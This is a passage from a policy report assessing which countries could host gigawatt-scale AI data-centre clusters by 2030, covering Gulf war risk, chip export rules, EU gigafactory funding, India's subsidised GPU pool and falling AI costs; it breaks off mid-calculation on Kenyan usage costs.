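| Return compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE would drop from first to sixth of the ten countries in the long war. An eighteen-month delay alone would move it only to fourth, so insurance and construction costs account for much of the drop. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also mention disruption at the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah and the difficulty of persuading engineers to work within range of Iranian missiles.

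The insurance assumptions look optimistic. One cited estimate put war cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, nineteen times the price before the fighting. If that is a yearly price, it is five times what the long-war scenario assumes. At New Carlisle's cost, a 100 MW site would be worth about $3.2 billion, and insuring all of it would cost $160 million a year. Over twelve years, the insurance would total about $1.3 billion in today's money, or 13% of the site's life-cycle value.

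Owners wouldn't have to pay that price for all twelve years if the fighting stopped, and a government could insure the site. But in the current shortage, a developer that lost 100,000 chips in an attack might wait a long time for replacements even if its insurer paid at once. The Carnegie scenarios include higher costs and a late start but not the loss of a working cluster.

The first phase at Abu Dhabi seems to have lost little time so far, which is closer to the short-war scenario. Its construction was well under way before the war began, though, so its progress is weaker evidence about the later phases. Humain said in September that its own schedule was on track. Saudi Arabia is still within range of attack. A MEED headline of 9 December refers to repairs at the Kingdom Centre, a Riyadh skyscraper, after a strike by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that Iran supports.

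### What they could host by 2030

The table shows how far each country has got.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | Humain's 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Permission for chips | No licence for the government, listed American companies or, until April 2027, G42 and Core42 | Chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s for Humain; further licences as needed |
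| Built | 200 MW in Abu Dhabi; 100 MW in Ajman almost ready | First 100 MW at Oxagon under construction |
| Running | Nothing confirmed at the Abu Dhabi campus, where commissioning has begun | Nothing yet at Humain's three large projects |

The UAE needs another 800 MW at Stargate UAE to reach the threshold for a large cluster. If Khazna built 200 MW phases one at a time, at 19 months each, it would finish in 2033. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to build at least two phases at a time, which is realistic for a company that has just completed 300 MW at two sites. It also has OpenAI as a committed user, and its main American partners no longer need licences. The UAE will more likely than not have a gigawatt by the end of 2030, perhaps over several linked sites. The full 5 GW would be a frontier cluster, but the UAE has finished 4% of it and may be redesigning the rest.

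Saudi Arabia would have to move much faster than it has. Even at the pace of American projects, a site needs approval by about the end of 2027 to be full by the end of 2030, and so far Humain has one known tenant, for up to 50 MW at Oxagon. Uptime Institute expects about a quarter of announced power to come into use. That share is a crude guide to any one country, but it would give the UAE 1.25 GW of its 5 GW and Humain less than 500 MW of its 1.9 GW by 2030.

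### The dispute over Gulf hosting

Supporters argue that the chip sales keep wealthy, ambitious states on American technology. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told Hancock that G42 and Humain both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem, and that outside investors are a way to keep their access. On this view, refusing to sell the chips would push them towards Huawei.

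Huawei couldn't currently supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia with enough chips for a large cluster. A 1 GW site with the same mix of chips as OpenAI's data centres would need the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, and Chinese developers want those chips too. Washington could therefore have held out for stricter terms without losing the Gulf to China. The argument that stricter terms would push the Gulf towards China will be stronger around 2030 if Huawei solves its memory shortage, and a data centre that already runs on Nvidia's software would be less likely to switch then.

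The Gulf can also add capacity while American developers wait for grid power. But during a chip shortage, chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable elsewhere. The July rule is meant to help the UAE without compromising construction in the United States, which is easy only if American sites run out of power before chips. That may happen in some states, so the benefit is real but probably modest.

Security is the most common objection. According to Freifeld, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised the July rule for letting G42 receive chips without a licence despite reported concerns that they could be diverted to China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

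Al Kaissi has a good case on stolen chips, because inspectors can count the racks in a guarded campus with a few large tenants much more easily than they can trace servers through dozens of small resellers. Stolen models are a harder problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. Anyone with enough access to the building or its network could try to steal it, including the host's own intelligence services.

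An American operator can limit the risk of theft by encrypting the parameters, vetting its staff and keeping its newest models in the United States. But keeping the best models away removes much of the reason to build a frontier cluster in the Gulf. The sensible compromise would be to use Gulf sites mostly for inference with models that the developer has already released, because their theft would do less damage.

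The two sides also disagree about who would have leverage over whom. The United States can refuse to supply replacement chips, and its position is strong now because of G42's April deadline. The UAE also has leverage, as the landlord of a large site and a major investor. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, and Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a $20–30 billion financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). A company that depends on one state for sites, customers and capital may find it hard to refuse that state's requests.

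American leverage also requires officials willing to use it. Warren alleges that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, President Trump's crypto company. Whatever influenced the decision, licence-free access removes a check on these exports. Each licence application had given other departments a chance to object, but a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration.

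Phillips-Robins and colleagues object to authoritarian hosts in general. They argue that such governments could use AI for repression at home and military power abroad, and are more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a serious accident. Citizens of the UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot vote out their national governments.

Defenders of Gulf hosting can reply that it doesn't give a government control of the models, and that the government could buy the same AI services from a data centre in Virginia. If the world has 100 to 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030, Stargate UAE would be at most 1% of it. These points answer the fear that the Gulf will lead in AI, but they are weaker on repression, because Emirati agencies may now buy chips without a licence. A security service with its own chips could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without relying on a foreign company that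 might refuse to serve it.

The war has made physical risk the hardest objection to dismiss. Copies of a model can be stored in other countries so that it survives an attack, and dispersed underground sites would be harder to hit, but neither measure protects a training run in progress from losing its chips or electricity. A hyperscaler with sites on several continents could keep operating if it lost one in Abu Dhabi, while the UAE would lose much of its AI capacity at once. American companies can therefore reasonably accept a Gulf site as one of many, but putting their largest cluster there would be much riskier.

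## Which other countries could host a large cluster by 2030

India and France are the most likely countries outside the United States, China and the Gulf to host a gigawatt of AI computing by the end of 2030. Canada, the Nordic countries, Malaysia, South Korea, Australia and Brazil could each do it if one large project went well. Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany probably won't. None of these countries outside the United States, China and the Gulf is likely to host a frontier cluster.

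These countries all start from a low base. The largest known site in any of them is DayOne's 473 MW campus in Malaysia. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. They knew of no major AI site operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy.

The announced projects are much bigger. Europe 2031 lists projects of a gigawatt or more in India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France and Portugal. The list includes planned sizes but not how much has been built, so a project's inclusion is weak evidence that the site will exist in 2030.

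### Five conditions for a host

A country needs all of the following to host a large cluster:

- **Firm power.** The site must be able to draw a gigawatt at any hour, which wind and solar farms can't supply without storage or backup. Over a year this comes to nearly 9 TWh, about 0.5% of the electricity India generates but around 6% of Norway's.
- **Time.** The developer must get approval early enough to connect the site and fill it with chips by the end of 2030.
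- **Permission.** The United States must allow the chips to go to that country and that buyer.
- **A payer.** Some company or government must commit about $32 billion, going by New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt.
- **Security.** Investors must expect the site to survive war, sabotage and changes of government for long enough to earn their money back.

Time rules out the most projects. The Carnegie estimates of the time to first chips, which come from past and announced projects, give a rough deadline for approval:

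latest approval = end of 2030 − months to first chips − 12 months to fill the site

A typical American project needs approval by the end of 2027. The deadline is February 2027 in the United Kingdom, but it has already passed in South Korea (August 2026) and Germany (June 2026). Most of the other countries in the Carnegie model need two to three years to get the first chips running, so their deadlines fall between now and the end of 2027.

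These dates are for a 100 MW site, and a gigawatt site normally takes longer to fill. But a country needs only one fast project to host a large cluster. New Carlisle, for example, was much faster than the American median.

### India, France and the Nordic countries

India has the most announced capacity of these candidates, with one 3 GW project and two of 1 GW, but the sites running today are far smaller. Colt, a data-centre company, took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW site there, although this includes early planning that the Carnegie estimates leave out. India's grid is large enough for a gigawatt, and its companies don't need American licences for chips. Foreign operators that serve customers worldwide also get a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than $500 million for an eligible 100 MW site. They think faster approvals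 would attract companies at a lower cost to the state. In their model, India would overtake the United States if it could build as quickly as the UAE. Whether India can host a large cluster by 2030 probably depends on transmission. An interstate line started now would be ready in mid-to-late 2029 if there were no land disputes, but a dispute of a year or two could delay it past 2030.

France is the strongest candidate in Europe. Europe 2031 expects it to have 37% of the continent's AI capacity in 2031, or nearly 8 GW, including at least one site of about a gigawatt. The government has identified twelve sites where it has already dealt with land permits, and four more beside power stations that could connect almost immediately. French nuclear plants supply firm power, and French companies can import chips without a licence. A joint venture with the UAE, backed by Abu Dhabi's MGX, is worth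 more than $30 billion, about the price of one gigawatt of capacity. But little of the expected capacity is running yet, and most of Europe's AI compute is still in the Nordic countries. The main obstacle is turning investment pledges into chip orders soon enough. France has announced €109 billion for AI as a whole, but such pledges can include money that investors never spend.

The Nordic countries have cool weather, hydropower and wind, and their governments offer low electricity taxes and quick permits. Finland does especially well in the Carnegie model because its authorities handle several permits at once and its wind farms often produce a surplus. The region's largest project on Europe 2031's list is a Norwegian site of more than 500 MW. Norway should have about 1.9 GW of AI capacity in 2031, enough for a large cluster only if one operator controls more than half of it. Norway could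 pay for a site itself, since its state fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The most likely obstacle is power transmission, which is already a bottleneck in Finland. Finland also has a long border with Russia, so investors may want to spread a large cluster over several sites.

### Canada, South Korea, Japan and Brazil

Canada has two announced projects, of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW, but no known AI site close to either size. It has hydropower, a cool climate and unrestricted access to chips, and it is close to most of the companies that might rent a gigawatt. It would also gain if more American states and towns paused construction, since a year's delay puts American sites behind Canadian ones in the Carnegie model. But its most likely customers can also build at home. The outcome probably depends on whether an American company signs up for a gigawatt by the end of 2027, and on whether a province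 is willing to supply one customer with that much electricity.

South Korea has announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW. Its companies don't need American licences, and a data centre can charge more there than in most other countries in the Carnegie model. Its grid is the main problem. More than half of its power upgrade projects in recent years have been late, and a project that doesn't yet have approval will have to be faster than usual. North Korea's missiles are another risk, although Samsung and SK Hynix have still invested far more than $32 billion in South Korean factories.

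Japan could afford a large cluster and can import the chips freely, but Europe 2031 mentions no Japanese project larger than several hundred megawatts. The most likely obstacle is the grid connection. The wait around Tokyo is more than five years, so a site there that applies now would miss 2030. A developer could link several sites in regions with shorter queues, but would need to start very soon. Japan also imports most of its fuel, which leaves it exposed to crises like the one in the Strait of Hormuz.

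Brazil has plans for data centres of 1.5 GW and 1 GW, and a large supply of hydropower. South America has very few AI data centres of any kind, so these would be a big jump for the region. Brazil's best chance is an American owner, because a Brazilian company now needs a licence to import leading AI chips. Brazil has to compete for American owners with Canada and India, where a local partner can also buy chips. Finding an owner in time is the obstacle most likely to decide whether Brazil hosts a large cluster by 2030.

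### The United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Malaysia

The largest British project with a clear timetable, a 720 MW site in Northumberland, won't reach full size until 2036. The main obstacle is still the grid, where connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain, so a Scottish site has a better chance of being ready by 2030. The government offers cheaper electricity in its AI Growth Zones and hopes the zones will bring grid connections forward by up to five years.

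Germany hosts JUPITER, a public supercomputer with about 24,000 H100 equivalents, and a private site of more than 500 MW is planned. The German grid is so congested that some developers are reportedly going to Belgium. Developers could avoid the queue for a grid connection by using old industrial sites that already have gigawatt connections, but they would have to convert one almost immediately to host a large cluster by 2030.

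Australia has a plan for a gigawatt-scale site, strong sun and plenty of land. The government promises regulatory priority to data centres that pay for renewable energy and share benefits with local people. Australia has no major AI site running yet, and it first needs a customer willing to place a gigawatt of computing so far from most users.

Malaysia is closest to a gigawatt today because of DayOne's campus, and grid connections there take less than three years. What happens next probably depends on the American rule of November 2026, since any developer that was counting on Chinese tenants will need new ones.

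### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union (EU) wants to help companies build up to seven "AI gigafactories", which can need much less than a gigawatt of power despite their name. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives the minimum sizes and planned funding.

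| Terms for each site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
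| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100e and 930 MW. Oracle's data centre at Abilene already has 1,019,000 H100e. The power requirement is much more demanding than the chip requirement. Epoch AI expects 2030 chips to provide 4 million H100e per gigawatt, so 100,000 H100e would need only 25 MW. If the consortia fill all 930 MW with such chips, they will have about 3.7 million H100e.

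This still wouldn't be one large cluster, because the sites will belong to different consortia and EuroHPC JU expects them to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A consortium may build as much as it likes at one site, but it gets no extra EU money for that. The maximum of €1 billion for a large site would be less than 4% of the cost of a gigawatt.

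#### Who would pay

The headline figure for the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that only about €1 billion of this was committed. National governments must at least match that sum, so the firm public money is about €2 billion. The largest technology companies invest that much in little more than a day. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed on.

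Governments won't pay for construction. They will buy computing time over five years once a site is running, so the consortium has to raise the money first. The EU's purchases also can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need equipment worth:

€1 billion ÷ 0.17 = €5.9 billion

EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A large site that costs about that much would reach the 17% limit well before it received €1 billion, so total public funding could be less than €10 billion unless consortia build more than the minimum.

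Private investors will want to know who will use the rest of the capacity. In *Built for Purpose?*, Sieker (2025) counted 36 models that had each taken more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. American developers had made 28 of them, and Mistral, the only European company on the list, had made two. Sieker concluded that Europe was unlikely to find a single big customer to fill each gigafactory, and suggested serving many smaller companies, start-ups and universities instead.

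Demand has risen a lot since Sieker wrote this in October 2025, so a site with power and chips could probably find tenants, though many would be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large early tenants that make a site profitable. The tender can also exempt the services they sell from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. This makes the sites easier to finance but weakens the main reason for building them, which is to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

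The chips will be mostly American too. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware. Letters of intent don't reserve chips, so the consortia will still have to compete with buyers who order years ahead.

#### What has happened so far

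The European Commission proposed five AI gigafactories in April 2025 and received 76 non-binding expressions of interest that June, the same month the data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the Commission had not yet published its call for bids, and Abilene was running about 100,000 of the chips, with at least as much computing power as two large gigafactories of the minimum size.

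In October, after receiving no bids, the Commission moved the call's deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last few days, so this doesn't prove a lack of interest. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the medium sites until February, because some governments hadn't finished approving their share of the money. For technical reasons, anyone who had already submitted a bid had to resubmit it.

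At least one serious group is bidding for an AI gigafactory. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan to link sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose. Oulu and Valmiera are more than 800 km apart, but that wouldn't prevent them from training a model together. The rules require one site to reach 75,000 H100e by itself.

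Eighteen EU countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe. The Netherlands and Romania, which both have private projects of more than 500 MW, have not signed it. Norway and the United Kingdom can't host a gigafactory because they are outside the EU.

EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. The large sites could therefore start in the second half of 2028, and the medium ones somewhat later. The expansion can take up to another year after the new EU money arrives. Even without further delays, the gigafactories will probably reach full size in 2029 or 2030.

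Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the gigafactory programme is likely to steer capital towards projects that are slower than commercial ones. The record so far supports them on speed. But a guaranteed public customer may help a European company that can't borrow as cheaply as Google, and the programme doesn't stop anyone from building without it. France's prepared sites matter more than the gigafactories for hosting a gigawatt cluster.

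### A forecast of regional shares in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China 15%, Europe just over 5%, and all other countries 11%. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts and assumes a world total of about 370 GW, which is at the high end of current estimates.

The figure for Europe comes from a database of running and announced sites of at least 10 MW, which add up to about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share would reach 8% in 2028 and then fall as other regions grew faster. This assumes that developers complete most of what they have announced. If only a quarter of the planned additions came into use, as Uptime Institute's rule of thumb suggests, Europe would have about 7 GW in 2031, or 2% of the forecast total. Sites that haven't been announced yet could still open by 2031 and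 make up some of the difference.

The 11% for other countries is harder to support with known projects:

11% × 370 GW ≈ 41 GW

The gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 lists for these countries come to almost 24 GW:

| Country | Listed projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
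| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

Even if developers finished every project in the table on time, the missing 17 GW would take 34 more sites of 500 MW each. Some of it will come from Australia, Malaysia and Japan, where companies plan sites of several hundred megawatts, and some from unannounced projects. That is still a lot to add in five years to countries that now have no gigawatt site.

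The 11% share is plausible. These countries already host roughly 13% of the world's AI compute, judging by the customs data and Europe's 5%, so 11% would be a slight decline. The world total of 370 GW is doubtful. If it were 220 GW, 11% would be 24 GW, which is about the list's total.

The American share, just under 70% of 370 GW, is about 255 GW, or a fifth of all the generating capacity on the American grid today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the country added only about 50 GW of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Construction has sped up since then, but it would have to speed up far more to support 255 GW of AI data centres by 2031.

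The American share is what remains after subtracting the other three, so any error in those carries over to it. The forecast also mixes hosting with ownership. Europe's figure counts data centres located there, whoever owns them, while China's starts from an estimate of the chips that Chinese companies own. A Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia could therefore count towards both China and the rest of the world.

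Europe 2031 also describes a second scenario, in which Europe's share rises to 15%, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share. Europe would then have about 56 GW, more than two and a half times the capacity in the paper's European database. Most of the extra sites would open in 2030 or 2031, and only if governments had decided in 2026 to pursue them. The state of the gigafactory call in December suggests that Europe isn't on this path.

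### Likely, possible and unlikely hosts

The table gives each country's prospects of hosting a gigawatt at one site, or a few linked ones, by the end of 2030.

| Country | Largest known plan | Running now | Main obstacle | Large cluster by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 GW | Much smaller sites, such as 100 MW in Mumbai | Transmission lines and land | Likely |
| France | About 1 GW | A small part of Europe's 2 GW | Turning pledges into chip orders | Likely |
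| Canada | 2.4 GW | No known site near 1 GW | A committed customer | Possible |
| Nordic countries | Over 500 MW, in Norway | Most of Europe's AI compute, over many sites | Transmission | Possible |
| Malaysia | Several hundred MW | 473 MW at DayOne's campus | American rules on owners and Chinese customers | Possible |
| South Korea | 3 GW | No major AI site known in June 2026 | Late grid upgrades | Possible |
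| Australia | About 1 GW | No major AI site known in June 2026 | A committed customer | Possible |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW | No known site near 1 GW | An American owner | Possible |
| Japan | Several hundred MW | No known site near 1 GW | Grid connection | Unlikely |
| United Kingdom | 720 MW, by 2036 | No known site near 1 GW | Grid connection | Unlikely |
| Germany | Over 500 MW | JUPITER, with 24,000 H100e | Grid connection | Unlikely |

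"Likely" here means only somewhat better than even. If each large project has a one-in-four chance of reaching its planned power, as Uptime Institute's estimate implies, and projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of a country's *n* projects does so is:

1 − 0.75^*n*

This gives India, with three projects, a 58% chance, and Canada, South Korea and Brazil, with two projects each, a 44% chance each. These figures are only a starting point, because a late transmission line or a change in American policy could stop several projects at once, and Uptime Institute's estimate has no deadline. But India's 3 GW project would count even if only a third of it were complete.

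Other evidence changes this ranking. France has fewer gigawatt projects than India but has already dealt with permits and grid access at some sites, the slowest steps elsewhere. South Korea ranks lower because of its grid, and Brazil because of the licence rules. Malaysia has no gigawatt project on the list, but it only needs to double what it already has. Portugal is also possible, since it has a gigawatt-scale project and the same access to chips as France. The projects in the Netherlands, Romania and Italy would each have to grow well beyond their planned size.

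Only the United States is likely to host a frontier cluster (about 4 GW or more) by 2030, because China lacks the chips and the Gulf states have built too little so far.

None of the countries in the table is likely to host a frontier cluster, because none has an announced 4 GW site. India could reach 4 GW only by linking nearly all the sites on its list under one operator. France would have to build half of its forecast 2031 capacity a year early and put it all in one cluster. Either cluster would cost about $130 billion, and the few companies that can spend that much already have U.S. sites they can expand.

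## What countries without large clusters can use

Most countries won't host a gigawatt of AI computing by 2030, but people in nearly all of them can already use models that run abroad. This costs very little for everyday questions. Relying on models hosted abroad works less well for a country that wants to adapt models to its own languages and laws, train new ones, or keep its services running during a dispute with the supplier.

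### Four routes and who controls them

| Route | What it allows | Typical cost | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a foreign model over the internet | Use and limited adaptation | A fraction of a cent for a simple question | The developer or its home government |
| Renting chips from a foreign cloud company | Use, adaptation and training | About $2 or more per chip for each hour | The cloud company, its home government or the host government |
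| Running an open-weight model on local hardware | Use and adaptation | A few thousand dollars for a desktop computer, several hundred thousand for a large server | Nobody, once the model is downloaded |
| Applying to a public computing scheme | Use, adaptation and some training | Less than the market price | The government that runs the scheme |

Customers in countries without large clusters can use foreign models over the internet. They send text to a data centre abroad, get an answer back and pay according to the length of both. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on the customer's examples. The developer usually keeps the resulting parameters, so a customer who loses the account also loses the adapted model. American developers already refuse to serve some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The law may also prevent a court or health ministry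 from sending sensitive records abroad.

A customer who rents chips can choose the model, keep the parameters and train from scratch. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, says that India's subsidised price of ₹65 an hour is nearly a third of the global average. That implies an average of about ₹200, or a little over $2. At $2 per chip per hour, fine-tuning a model on eight chips for a week costs about $2,700, and training one on 1,000 chips for a month costs about $1.5 million. These sums are small for an American company but not for a Kenyan university. Renting a single eight-chip server for just over five days costs $2,000, which is roughly Kenya's yearly economic output per person.

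Whether an open-weight model will run on local hardware depends mainly on memory:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 15 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs 1,000 gigabytes, which requires a server with several of the newest data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer card were a year or less behind the frontier. That comparison probably understates the gap, because small models tend to know fewer facts, especially in languages with little text online.

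### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

The best-known evidence on unequal access is *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at the University of Oxford. It found that the large cloud companies rent out AI chips in only 30 countries, and it called places with none for hire "Compute Deserts", according to TIME.

A 2025 study found hubs with AI chips in 32 countries. It covered nine companies: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and three from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 132 such hubs, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Brazil was the only country in South America with a hub, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

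American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. At least 61 of the American-run hubs must therefore be outside the United States, which is more than half of the study's non-US hubs. A country can host a hub and still depend on an American company for every chip in it.

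Developers in countries without large clusters can rent compute abroad. A developer in Nairobi, for example, can rent chips in Johannesburg, about 2,900 km away, with a delay of some 15 milliseconds each way. The Decoder's claim that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed for training is therefore true of hosting but overstated for use. The main obstacles to renting are the price, the need to pay in foreign currency and the risk of losing access.

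The Oxford counts also leave out local companies and treat a hub with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to improve on these counts in a 2023 pilot, described in *The geography of AI compute*. The pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, but only 13 OECD member countries had chips suitable for training advanced models.

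The newer OECD count uses data collected automatically from seven cloud companies and sorts locations by their best chip. Some locations can support training, others only fine-tuning or inference, and many have no AI chips. This makes it easier to tell which cloud regions are useful for AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have or plan cloud regions in Indonesia, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), but that doesn't show how many AI chips a customer there could rent. The OECD can't supply that number either, because cloud companies don't publish it.

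The Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa is leading a $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa, according to TechRepublic. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $500 million would buy about 16 MW. Brazil's $4 billion pledge would buy about 125 MW at the same rate if the government spent all of it on data centres. PIB estimates that India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but only 3% of global data-centre capacity.

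There is little comparable public data on what developers in Africa and Latin America pay for chips or how long they wait for them, but the consequences are somewhat better documented. According to the NZ Herald, countries with little or no AI compute struggle to do scientific work, grow young companies and keep talented people. It is hard to say how much of this is due to compute, since these countries usually also have less research funding and lower salaries.

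### India's shared pool of chips

India is likely to host a large cluster by 2030, but its universities and start-ups would have no special right to use it. The IndiaAI Mission is meant to help them. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹104 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years, for chips, data, training courses and Indian models.

In India, companies such as Tata Communications and Yotta bid to supply the chips at the lowest hourly price. The government doesn't own most of the chips, but it pays part of the bill for approved users. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists start-ups, small firms, researchers and public agencies among those who can apply, and puts the subsidies allocated so far at about ₹13.3 billion.

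India's shared pool passed 34,000 chips in May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It had grown to only 38,231 by March 2026, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported by Lokmat Times (2026). Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) gives a national target of 100,000 by the end of 2026, which India will almost certainly miss.

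The official price of ₹65 an hour also understates what a good chip costs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average lowest bid at about ₹115 and the bid for an H100 at about ₹140. The government covers around 40% of the cost, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles records and press reports on the scheme. With that subsidy, an H100 would cost its user about ₹84 (90 cents) an hour, which is still cheap by international standards.

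By August 2026, the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool of chips could supply that many hours in ten days. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies and 76 to start-ups and small firms.

The 9.3 million hours evidently exclude the largest users, the companies building Indian models. The government supports 20 proposals to build them. One company, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

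#### Why most of the chips were idle

Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that only a fifth of the chips were in use. It attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users who couldn't afford their share of the cost. According to figures that veda.ng attributes to The Economic Times, suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, the scheme had assigned 12,638 to users, and the users were running 7,418.

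In October, an official told Business Standard that there was still "not enough uptake" in India. The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial prices. Foreign users may end up using some of the chips in a scheme for Indian developers, but the income should keep the suppliers in business until Indian demand grows.

For the next 10,000 chips, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as people apply. This protects the suppliers but moves the risk of idle chips to taxpayers. It also fixes the price while chips are improving quickly. If computing per dollar improves by 40% a year, the same rate as energy efficiency, then by the start of the fifth year the same money will buy nearly four times as much computing on new chips.

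India's experience shows the risk of measuring success by the number of chips. Faster approvals and larger subsidies for fewer users might have achieved more than another 10,000 chips. Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026) describes a state scheme that also allocates chips centrally, by feasibility and priority. That scheme could face the same delays.

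#### The pool compared with Colossus 2

If every chip in the Indian pool were as fast as an H100, the pool would have 38,231 H100e, or 2.6% of Colossus 2's capacity. Many of the chips are slower. The pool's chips belong to more than a dozen companies and are in different data centres, so they don't form one training cluster.

What a single user can do with a large allocation is more impressive. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve a third of that speed. Sarvam's reported six months, or 15.8 million seconds, would then allow:

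4,096 × 990 trillion × ⅓ × 15.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the threshold that only 36 models in the world exceeded in 2025, by Sieker's count. Developers spend much of their time on experiments and failed runs, so the final model would use less than this. But a public scheme like this can support a serious national model if it concentrates its chips on a few developers. Colossus 2 could do the full amount of computing in about twelve hours.

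### Falling prices and open-weight models

The strongest reason to think that hosting matters less than it seems is that the price of using AI is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year.

One example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, the cheapest model that could reach that score cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

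A whole country can afford a lot of AI at that price. If ten million Kenyans each asked ten such questions a day, they would ask 36.5 billion a year:

- At 30 cents each, the questions would cost about $11 billion, a third of the Kenyan government's budget.
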